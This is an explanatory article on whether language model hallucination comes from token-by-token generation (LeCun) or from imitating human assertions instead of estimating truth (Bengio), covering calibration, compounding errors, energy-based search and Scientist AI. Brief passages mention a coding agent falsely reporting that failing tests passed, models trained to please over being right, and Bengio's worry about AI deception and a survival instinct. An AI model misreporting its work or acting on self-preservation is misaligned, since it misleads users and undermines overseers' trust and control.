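# Is language model hallucination an architectural flaw or a lack of calibrated belief?

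## Hallucination, next-token prediction and calibration

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how texts tend to continue, and then writes by continuing whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call a fluent, confident statement a hallucination if it is false, or if it has no support in the model's training text or in the material the user supplied.

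As a small example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, whose initials are not PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three said that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

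Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who both received the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, explain hallucination differently. LeCun says language models hallucinate because they produce text one small piece at a time and have no model of the world to check it against. Bengio says their training taught them to imitate what people would say, when it should have taught them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

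Hallucinations have become much less common since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues note, but they still cause harm. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers after the court found that their brief cited legal authorities an AI system had made up.

### Kinds of hallucination

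"Hallucination" is a loose term. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, points out that the error is very different from hallucination in people. Researchers also disagree about what the term covers. Some count only false statements, while others count any statement that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under the second definition, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has hallucinated even if the guess is right. Long answers are even harder to score, because one answer may contain a dozen vague claims, two of them wrong.

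*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "factuality errors" for errors that conflict with facts about the world, and "faithfulness errors" for errors that conflict with, or go beyond, a text the user gave the model. Either can occur without the other.

A summary can match its source and still be false. ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes a case involving a Texas company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, whose website claimed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage at six hubs around the world. Reporters looking into the company found dead phone lines, executives with no trace online, and a domain registration that led to an AI website builder costing $2.99 a month. The company exists as a legal entity, but everything on its site appears to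 be fiction. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, still listed the company among the notable recipients of an industry award, as the website did. A summary can also be true but depart from its source, as when a model summarises a report that gets a date wrong and silently corrects it. So supplying a model with documents helps prevent errors about the world only as far as the documents are true.

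Researchers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in conflicting ways. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that the supplied context can neither confirm nor refute, while Kalai and colleagues define it as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. Describing hallucinations as being about the world or about a document avoids this confusion.

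Some of a model's factual errors are misconceptions copied from people. A model that says humans use only a tenth of their brains is repeating a claim it learned from the many people who have written it. Invented details, by contrast, tend to vary when the same question is asked several times, so some detection methods flag answers on which repeated attempts disagree. Terven and colleagues warn that such methods can miss consistent, systematic errors, and a well-learned misconception is likely to be one of these.

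In a deliberate falsehood, the system has the right answer available but outputs something else because an instruction or a learned goal favours it. For example, a coding agent might have a log in which the tests fail and tell its user that they passed. This may look just like a hallucination, but it has a different cause, and giving the agent better knowledge would not fix it.

LeCun's explanation applies to errors about the world and errors about a document, since in both cases the generator commits to words with nothing to check them against. It explains misconceptions less well, because a generator of any design could repeat a mistake that is common in its training text. Bengio's explanation covers misconceptions directly. It also covers deliberate falsehood, because people lie and a system that learns to write what people would write can learn to do the same. The two are most directly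 rival explanations of invented details, such as the meanings of PGGB.

### How a language model is built and used

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, may reach the model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This can make letters harder to count. DEEPSEEK contains one D, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many there are, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, and other systems gave answers as high as 7.

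The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Autoregressive generation produces text one token at a time, with each token conditioned on all the earlier ones. For example, if "Paris" opens a text with probability 0.001, "is" follows "Paris" with probability 0.2, and "big" follows "Paris is" with probability 0.01, then the text "Paris is big" has probability 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.000002.

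The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over texts, whatever its source. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that, from a purely statistical point of view that ignores computation, producing text word by word matters no more in a model than in a human speaker. In an interview published as Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), LeCun objected that a language model spends a fixed number of computational steps between input and output, whereas reasoning takes more steps for harder problems. Both points can be true, because the right next-token probabilities exist but a given network may be unable to compute them.

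Developers first train the model on text, a stage called pretraining, which yields a base model. Training adjusts the network so as to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = average of −log p(x) over the training texts x

With natural logarithms, a text to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the model lowers its loss by giving high probability to the texts that occur. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. In practice, training therefore consists of repeatedly predicting the next token.

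Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Suppose the training text often discusses who invented some device, and 70% of the relevant sentences name Smith while 30% name Jones. A model that assigns Smith a probability of 0.7 and Jones 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on the name. A model that assigns Smith 0.9 and Jones 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split in the text, and the figures would be the same if Jones had invented the device. Base models still learn many truths, because people repeat true things often and fairly consistently. For instance, language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how often each capital appears in the training data.

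The system generates text by drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities (or taking the most likely one), appending it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. Ordinary generation never goes back to remove a token, which is the starting point of LeCun's argument that errors compound over a long answer. Random drawing also explains why a model can contradict itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, instructing it to give a date only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. One would expect such scattered answers from a model that spreads its probability over many dates. That spread is a kind of uncertainty, but sampling hides it from the reader because each reply gives a single date without qualification.

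Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, human ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards. This stage removes many falsehoods, including some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can also encourage guessing. Many tests of language models use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, such as "I don't know". Under that rule, even a blind guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than an abstention scores.

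Reasoning models are also a product of post-training. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues infer that R1 is the better model for that task. R1 is still an autoregressive generator, so its success is evidence against the idea that producing text token by token makes such errors impossible to fix, at least when the model can work out the answer from the prompt. Spelling out steps would not help it produce a birthday that its training text never mentioned.

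### Calibration, posterior and world model

Calibration is a property of probabilities, usually illustrated with weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on. The table gives invented figures for two forecasters who covered the same 180 days and used each probability equally often.

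| Forecast chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Rainy days, forecaster A | Rainy days, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 15 (30%) |
| 30% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 24 (60%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |

Forecaster A is calibrated. Forecaster B is overconfident, because B's forecasts are closer to 0% and 100% than the outcomes justify. Both would pass a weaker test that compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain, since both gave an average forecast of 50% and it rained on half the days. Someone who forecast 50% every morning without checking the weather would pass both the weaker test and the strict one. Calibration requires only that forecasts express uncertainty accurately, so a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing.

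For language models, "calibration" can mean two things. A model is calibrated over texts if the probabilities it gives to texts match how often those texts occur in its training distribution. It is calibrated about truth if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The model that gave Smith 0.7 is perfectly calibrated over texts, but if Jones was the inventor, it has put most of its probability on a falsehood.

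Pretraining pushes models towards calibration over texts. Kalai and Vempala use this kind of calibration in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to prove that calibrated models err on certain facts. Calibration over texts can coincide with calibration about which answers are correct. In a multiple-choice exam, the model predicts a single letter, and if the source material has the right answers, the likely letter is also the correct one. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on such questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

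A posterior is the probability of a statement after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by updating the prior, which is the probability before the evidence. In the Brownsville example, a reporter who has read the company's website might think it 50% likely that the storage business exists, and then find every phone line dead. If every line would be dead for 2% of real businesses and 80% of invented ones, the posterior is 0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 2.4%. If fifty other websites then copied the company's claims word for word, the claims would become far more frequent as text, but the posterior should hardly move, because a copy is not independent evidence. A model that matches the frequency of texts would still give the claims a higher probability, and this gap between frequency and posterior concerns Bengio.

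A good posterior also helps a system decide when to abstain. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule with an adjustable threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, an error loses 0.85, and an abstention earns zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds 0.85. A model as overconfident as forecaster B would answer whenever it put that probability at 90%, but it would be right only 70% of the time and lose an average of 0.15 per question. Penalties for error thus give a model an incentive to abstain, but it can abstain at the right times only if its confidence tracks its accuracy.

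A world model is an internal model of how things are and how they change, which a system can consult to predict or to check. In the Shaastra interview, LeCun defines it more specifically as a system that has learned to predict what state or states of the world would follow from an action. A machine with such a model can try out sequences of actions internally and keep one that reaches its goal. LeCun sees reasoning as this kind of search, and he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models "just produce an answer, a token". His definition suits a robot better than a system answering a question about an acronym, because knowing what follows from actions won't reveal what PGGB stands for. To prevent hallucinations, a world model must also include ordinary facts and some record of which facts it lacks.

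### Why the diagnosis matters

The two explanations call for different fixes. LeCun wants a different generator. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he told his audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence will require a new approach. Bengio instead proposes changing the training target, so that his system, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate how probable statements are. A neural network could still do the estimating.

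Each explanation also implies that the fix suggested by the other would not be enough. A system that produced whole answers at once would still favour Smith over Jones if it were trained to match the same text. If LeCun is right, a system that wrote token by token would still go wrong in long answers, even with an excellent training target.

Kalai and colleagues propose a smaller change than either LeCun or Bengio. They trace hallucination to training objectives and to the way developers grade models, and deny that it is an inherent defect of language models. They would keep the architecture and the pretraining but change the grading so that it no longer penalizes a model for admitting that it is unsure. This is closer to Bengio's view than to LeCun's, since it blames what training rewards. But if better grading turned out to be enough, developers could bring hallucination under control without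 building LeCun's or Bengio's alternative.

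## LeCun's case against token-by-token generation without a world model

LeCun's best-known argument about hallucination is a short calculation. Picture every possible answer to a question as a path through a tree that branches at each token. The acceptable answers form a much smaller tree inside it. A model that writes one token at a time, and never erases, has to stay inside the smaller tree at every step. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, writes e for the probability that any given token leads out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

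P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The model stays within the set of correct answers for one token with probability 1 − e. If that probability is the same at every token, whatever came before, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.1%, this is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% at 10,000. The table gives values for other error rates.

| Chance of error per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
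|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting e tenfold lets a model write answers ten times as long with the same chance of success. In Twitter posts from March 2023, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. The practical force of his argument therefore depends on how small e is, which the formula doesn't specify. If e is one in a hundred thousand, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but a 10,000-token answer is right about nine times in ten.

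"Correct" is also a demanding standard here, because one slip in 1,000 tokens counts the same as complete nonsense. A historian who gets 99.9% of claims right has only a 37% chance of writing 1,000 claims without a mistake, but people don't conclude from this that historians are fundamentally unreliable. LeCun also argues that language models drift. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that errors accumulate, so an answer becomes more likely to be nonsensical as it gets longer.

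Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the formula assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview, and by September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

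A hypothetical example shows how much it matters. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its questions, which cover subjects it knows well, and errs on 0.2% of tokens on the other half. Its average e is still 0.1%. At 10,000 tokens the formula gives a success rate of under 0.01%, but the true rate is 50%, because the model answers every question on the subjects it knows without error. The assumption of a constant e is also doubtful. Most tokens in an answer are grammar or filler, and only a few determine whether a fact is right. A model that must get ten facts right, with a 99% chance on each, succeeds about 90% of the time whether it spreads them over 1,000 tokens or 10,000. As for recovery from errors, commenters in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objected early on that a model writing out its working can reach a wrong answer and then correct it.

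Fridman asked whether answers might tend to return to the truth, because it is presumably well represented in the training text. LeCun said no, and described the problem as a struggle against the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible texts grows so fast with length that training can cover almost none of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. But a trained model gives nearly all of them a probability close to zero, so we can't tell from their number alone how often the model produces an unacceptable one.

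The formula explains even less about short answers. A date takes only a few tokens, and if e is 0.1%, a five-token answer should be right 99.5% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, all of them wrong. If e is much higher for questions like this, then the errors come from the high e rather than the length of the answer, and the high e still needs explaining.

### Computation, planning, experience and rare prompts

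LeCun's other arguments don't depend on the formula. One is that language models use a fixed amount of computation per token. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the computation that goes into an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens, even if the question is impossible to answer.

This is in tension with the compounding-error argument. If computation grows only with the number of tokens written, a model can do more work on a hard problem only by writing more, and under the formula every extra token is another chance to go wrong. Reasoning models write more anyway. LeCun told Gamble that chain-of-thought, or writing out intermediate steps, is "a very, very inefficient way" to make a next-token predictor approach reasoning, which is a much weaker criticism than calling it doomed.

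LeCun also objects that language models don't plan what they are going to say. He told Fridman that a bilingual person explaining a mathematical idea works out the thought first, more or less independently of whether they will express it in French or English. He compared a language model to someone who answers a question automatically while concentrating on another task. Generating text this way could produce an invented citation. Once a model has written "The leading case on this point is", the grammar requires the name of a case, and if the model has none available, a made-up name will fit the sentence as well as a real one.

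Fridman replied that generating one token at a time might be good enough if the model behind the tokens were sophisticated. LeCun answered that this assumes language models have an internal world model. The dispute is then about what the network represents internally, since a system can plan a whole sentence and still produce it one token at a time. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the contrast between language models and world models, arguing that the former are a special case of the latter.

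LeCun also thinks that most of what babies learn by watching objects fall, roll and stay put is absent from text, because people don't need to tell each other what they all know. He grants that a model trained on text can probably learn some of this knowledge, such as that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers.

LeCun usually supports this argument by comparing amounts of data, and his figures have changed. In his 2024 slides, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes of visual input, about 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a language model. By September 2025, PPC Land reports, his estimates were 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the text, and in 2026 he told Gamble that the two are of roughly the same order. The amount of text had grown, and he had cut his estimate for each optic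 nerve fibre from ten bytes a second to one. These changes eliminated the fiftyfold gap, though LeCun can still argue that sight carries a different kind of information.

The connection to hallucination is less clear. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes common sense as a collection of models of the world that indicate what is likely, plausible or impossible. A system with such models could reject an answer in which a dropped cup floats, but it would have no reason to reject 15 June as a stranger's birthday, because that date is plausible.

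LeCun's argument about rare prompts is the one that best fits invented facts. He told Fridman that developers can fine-tune a model on good answers to perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, because people tend to ask similar things, but that there are too many other questions for anyone to cover. He gave two examples of changes to a prompt that can take a model outside its training and make it fail: adding a random string of characters, and replacing a few English words with the same words in another language. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he added that a system that had appeared amazingly smart can suddenly lack a basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

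The PGGB question is a good example of one from the tail. But rare questions are hard for any system that learns from examples, however it produces its output. LeCun's objection applies to token-by-token generation in particular only if a system that searches for answers with a world model could handle questions it has never seen. That is plausible for problems that can be solved by reasoning, but not for unfamiliar acronyms.

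### From the 2022 position paper to AMI Labs

LeCun's programme began with video rather than hallucination. In colloquium slides from April, LeCun (2022) objected that a generative model has to predict every detail of a world that is only partly predictable. His position paper of the same year, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as an alternative.

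LeCun presented the compounding-error formula in his opening statement at a debate in New York on 24 March 2023, then posted it online. The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, listed him on the "yes" side. He added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer training, might lower e, but the model would still be autoregressive and its errors would still compound.

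A year later, in his Harvard slides, LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also listed factual answers, reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things these models are not good for.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, The Decoder reported. He now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University. His emphasis has also changed. He didn't mention the formula in his 2026 conversations with Gamble and with Manyika, though he didn't withdraw it in either. He still argues that language models cannot search for an answer, cannot predict the consequences of actions, learn from too narrow a source, and break down on rare cases. He now makes an exception for coding and mathematics because,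 he says, reasoning in those fields consists mostly of manipulating symbols.

LeCun has also narrowed his criticism to exclude systems in which a language model produces many candidate token sequences and a separate network rates them and picks the best. He told Manyika that these are "no longer pure LLMs", and that they perform a primitive form of the search he wants. This description is fair, but it makes his diagnosis harder to test. If a product built around a language model stops hallucinating, he can attribute the success to the search. Even if his case against pure language models is right, it may then be of little help in understanding the systems people actually use. A reasoning model that writes one long chain of steps and then answers is a better test, because it has no separate network choosing between candidates.

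### Searching for an answer before wording it

LeCun proposes that a system work out the content of an answer before putting it into words. Its central part would be an energy-based model, a network that takes a question x and a candidate answer y and outputs a single number, F(x, y), measuring how badly they fit. This number, called the energy, is near zero for a good answer and high for a bad one.

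In the design he described to Fridman, an encoder first turns the prompt into a representation, which is a list of numbers. A predictor may then propose a representation of the answer as a starting point. The system computes the energy of that proposal, works out which small change to its numbers would lower the energy fastest, makes the change, and repeats. This is gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, but here it adjusts the answer's representation rather than the network. If the representation were a single number z with energy (z − 3)², a search starting from z = 0 with a step size of 0.25 would move to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and the energy would fall from 9 to 2.25, 0.56 and 0.14. A hard question can take more steps than an easy one, which addresses the objection about fixed computation. When the energy is low enough, a decoder turns the representation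 into text.

LeCun said in the interview that the decoder is autoregressive and can be very simple. In 2023 he had written that a solution would require language models to stop being autoregressive, but the last stage of this design still generates text token by token and could still make errors. The difference is that the system now determines its content before it starts writing. If that is enough to prevent hallucination, then the cause was the lack of a plan rather than token-by-token output.

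The search runs over representations because they are lists of numbers, which can be improved in small steps, unlike words. LeCun also gives up probabilities and looks only for a low energy, which avoids an enormous sum. An autoregressive model makes its probabilities add up to one over the vocabulary, once per token. Miranda (2026) points out in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that a model scoring whole sequences would have to do this over every possible sequence at once. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that means about 10⁹⁴ terms, compared with a million for the autoregressive model.

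If developers train such a network only by lowering the energies of matching questions and answers, it can end up assigning zero energy to every pair, a failure known as collapse. Contrastive methods also raise the energies of bad answers, but there are far too many bad answers to cover. LeCun prefers regularised methods, which limit how much of the space can have low energy, so that lowering it in one place raises it elsewhere.

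JEPA applies the same idea to learning a world model. Encoders turn a video and a copy with a region masked out into representations, and a predictor tries to produce the full video's representation from the masked copy's. The prediction error serves as the energy. The system doesn't have to reconstruct pixels, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. In LeCun's example of a car driving past trees on a windy day, the representation should record that leaves are moving, but not where each leaf goes. Collapse is a danger here too, because an encoder that gave every video the same representation would make prediction trivially easy. Part of the remedy is to require the representations to carry as much information about the video as possible.

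This becomes a world model in LeCun's sense when developers also give the predictor an action. For example, given dashcam footage and the fact that the driver has turned the wheel ten degrees to the right, the predictor predicts the representation of what the camera will see next. Some evidence suggests that the learning works for video. PPC Land reports that the prediction error of V-JEPA, the video version, rises dramatically when objects in a clip violate basic physics.

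This argument may not carry over to text. LeCun told Fridman that in language "we can get away without" joint embedding, because words are already abstract and leave out most of the unpredictable detail. That concession is significant because the strongest reason for preferring JEPA to generative models comes from video, while the hallucinations in question occur in text.

### What would stop a false birthday or an invented citation

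Suppose someone asks a finished system of this kind for Adam Kalai's birthday, and its training never included the date. Nothing in that training would lead the energy network to give 15 June a lower energy than 3 July. The search will settle on a date that depends on where it started, and the decoder will state that guess fluently, even though the system planned its answer in advance.

To abstain, the system would have to detect either that no answer has a low enough energy or that many different answers are about equally good. LeCun's framework can accommodate the second check because his models include a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that represents whatever the answer contains that the question doesn't settle. In the 2024 slides, a planner can try a set of values for this variable to find the possible outcomes and measure how uncertain the outcome is. If trying different values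 produces 365 different birthdays, the system has no basis for choosing one. LeCun presents this as a tool for planning actions, and someone would still have to build a version for factual questions and train it to answer "I don't know".

Energies are not probabilities, which complicates the first check. One can convert them, as LeCun notes, with the formula

P(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / Σ exp(−βF(x, y′))

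where β is a positive constant and the sum runs over all candidate answers y′. If only two dates are possible and both have an energy of 1, each gets a probability of 50%. If both have an energy of 5, each still gets 50%. So a low energy doesn't by itself mean that an answer is probably true. Over 365 dates the conversion is cheap, and a tie would give each date 1/365, which is a good reason to abstain. Over all possible texts it requires the sum that energy-based models were meant to avoid.

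Even then, the probabilities are only as good as the examples used to train the energy function. LeCun described to Fridman training a system to measure whether an answer is good, using pairs of questions and corresponding answers. If those answers come from ordinary human text, a popular mistake will get a low energy, and a better search will find it more reliably.

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. He was talking about curiosity, since a system that can identify its uncertain predictions can run experiments to test them. A chatbot needs the same ability in order to decline a question about a birthday it doesn't know. But this ability requires calibrated confidence, which neither the search nor the world model provides automatically.

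An invented citation is easier to prevent, because someone can look it up. LeCun's architecture allows for guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms in the function that the search has to minimise. A developer could add one that penalises any citation missing from a legal database, and this would probably keep made-up cases out of the output. But a developer can also check an ordinary language model's drafts against the same database and discard those that fail, so both systems would rely mainly on the database to prevent invented citations.

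AMI Labs may not settle the matter soon. Gamble lists its stated focus as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. In these areas, predicting the consequences of an action matters more than recalling an obscure fact.

### What the diagnosis predicts

If LeCun is right, errors should rise with length, but that alone would be weak evidence because almost any theory implies that a text with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. A stronger test is whether accuracy falls at the rate the formula predicts. If 90% of answers are correct at 1,000 tokens, about 81% should be correct at 2,000 and 35% at 10,000, with no levelling off. Drift also implies that a claim late in an answer should be less reliable than an equally difficult claim near the beginning, especially after an earlier mistake.

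The problem should also persist under any change in the reward. Better grading might teach a model to abstain more often, and LeCun himself says feedback can lower e, so a fall in hallucination after such training wouldn't refute him. It would count against him if accuracy stopped declining with length while the model still generated text token by token. His diagnosis could also fail in practice. If training cut e from 0.1% to 0.001%, accuracy would still decline exponentially with length, but 99% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, and few users would see a reason to replace the architecture.

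Finally, a system that searches for a whole answer before wording it should hallucinate less than an autoregressive model trained on the same text with the same reward, and its advantage should grow with the length of the answer. The comparison has to hold the training fixed because LeCun wants to change both how a system produces answers and what it learns from. If a system that had also learned from years of video hallucinated less, the improvement could come from the video.

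## Bengio's case against imitating human assertions

An early version of Bengio's argument is close to LeCun's, because it also concerns the lack of a separate world model. In their 2023 essay *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu divide reasoning into knowledge, which is a model of how the world works, and inference, which is using that model to answer questions. They illustrate the difference with the game of Go, which has a few simple rules but takes a very large neural network to play at champion level. They conclude that a world model should be compact, so that it carries over to new situations, and that an inference machine should be large.

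A language model uses one network both to model the world and to answer questions, which Bengio and Hu called an Achilles' heel. A network large enough to answer questions well can also learn an overcomplicated model of the world, and then fail on cases unlike its training data. They thought further scaling was unlikely to fix this, and cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

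They also warn against relying on a single world model. A finite amount of data usually fits many models, so a system that settles on one of them can be "confidently wrong". Suppose that everything written about a minor painter fits two accounts of her life equally well, one in which she was born in Lyon and one in which she was born in Geneva. A system that has settled on the Lyon account might give Lyon a probability of 98%. A system that keeps both accounts, and gives Lyon 98% under one and 2% under the other, would average them to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 50%. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, ordinary training allows the overconfident answer because both systems fit the training data equally well, so the usual training objectives don't favor the one that keeps both accounts.

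Bengio and Hu propose that the inference machine build each answer through a sequence of random choices, much as one could build a molecule atom by atom. They see this as a practical way to explore a space of answers too large to list, whereas LeCun objects to producing answers in steps because errors compound along the way.

### A request for true statements

The system proposed in the 2025 paper, Scientist AI, still has a separate world model and inference machine, but Bengio and colleagues now put much more weight on the argument against imitation. A model that learns to complete human text learns to predict how a person would continue it. They consider a prompt that includes the request "only make true statements". In human writing, what follows such a request isn't always true, because some of the people who receive it lie and others are mistaken. A model that continues the prompt as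 people would will therefore sometimes produce a falsehood.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 answers to people who asked for the truth, and 900 are true, 80 are honest mistakes and 20 are lies. A model that matches this text perfectly will answer such requests falsely 10% of the time. Asking for the truth may still help, because people might write falsehoods more often when they haven't been asked for it. But asking can't bring the model's error rate below that of the writers it imitates.

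Chatbots have also gone through post-training, so they are no longer pure imitators. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that this stage trains models to please people, which is not the same as training them to be right. His criticism is weaker where the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, as it can for mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests, because the model is then rewarded for being right. The criticism applies best to base models and to questions whose answers no program can check.

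Bengio agreed completely when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that current language models represent the truth internally and then distort it. He thinks reasoning about how things really are gives a system a strong advantage in making predictions, so training should favour such reasoning. But it is hard to find out what the model has learned, because asking it a question elicits what a person would answer. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

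### Where hallucination comes in

Bengio rarely uses the word "hallucination" in making this case. Bengio and Hu wrote of "factual errors", and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write of "confident falsehoods", but neither work uses the word. His main concern is AI systems that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. In a Davos interview reported by Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, he blamed the imitation of humans for a survival instinct in AI systems and did not mention factual errors.

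The argument about true statements applies directly to popular misconceptions, but extending it to invented details requires a further inference. People who don't know what PGGB stands for seldom publish a page saying that, so in written text the question usually comes with a definite answer. A model that imitates such text will tend to give one too. Someone asked in person would probably just say they didn't know, so the problem, at least for PGGB, comes from imitating what people publish rather than how they would answer in conversation.

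### How Scientist AI would separate claims from facts

The 2026 design centres on a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. The rest of the design is meant to make that probability describe the world rather than what people write.

Developers would first turn the training text into statements that are either true or false. For example, "Hello!" would become "Yoshua uttered Hello!" Most sentences would become communication acts, which record a claim's source, venue and date. Such a record is true if the source made the claim, even if the claim is nonsense. Developers would use a second format, called factual syntax, for direct measurements, the outputs of programs they have run, and proved theorems. The Predictor would also use factual syntax for hypotheses, whose truth it has to estimate.

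Training then consists of explaining the records. For each record that A wrote X, the procedure adds a latent variable for whether X is true. A component called the Explainer proposes other latent variables that might account for the record, such as A's motives. The Predictor assigns a probability to each variable, so it has to estimate whether X is true even in subjects such as history, where the data contain little besides people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor facts as explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a hundred laboratories report the same melting point for a compound, a single variable for the melting point explains all the reports, which the system would otherwise have to explain separately.

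The target of training is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the set of n training records, and P₀ is a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches zero only when all of the Predictor's answers equal this posterior. Ordinary pretraining aims at the frequencies of texts instead.

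The Predictor can answer a question by giving its probability directly or by averaging over several sets of latent statements that the Explainer proposes. Software around the Predictor can then report "true" for a probability near 1, "false" for one near 0, and "unknown" for anything in between. Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large, but the abstention rule they work out in full is about harm. It withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm by too much.

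### The flat-Earth example

One record in the 2026 paper is a 2025 statement from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The system would accept that the FAQ contains this claim, but treat the claim itself as a hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to give the hypothesis a negligible probability because it is incompatible with most of the other data.

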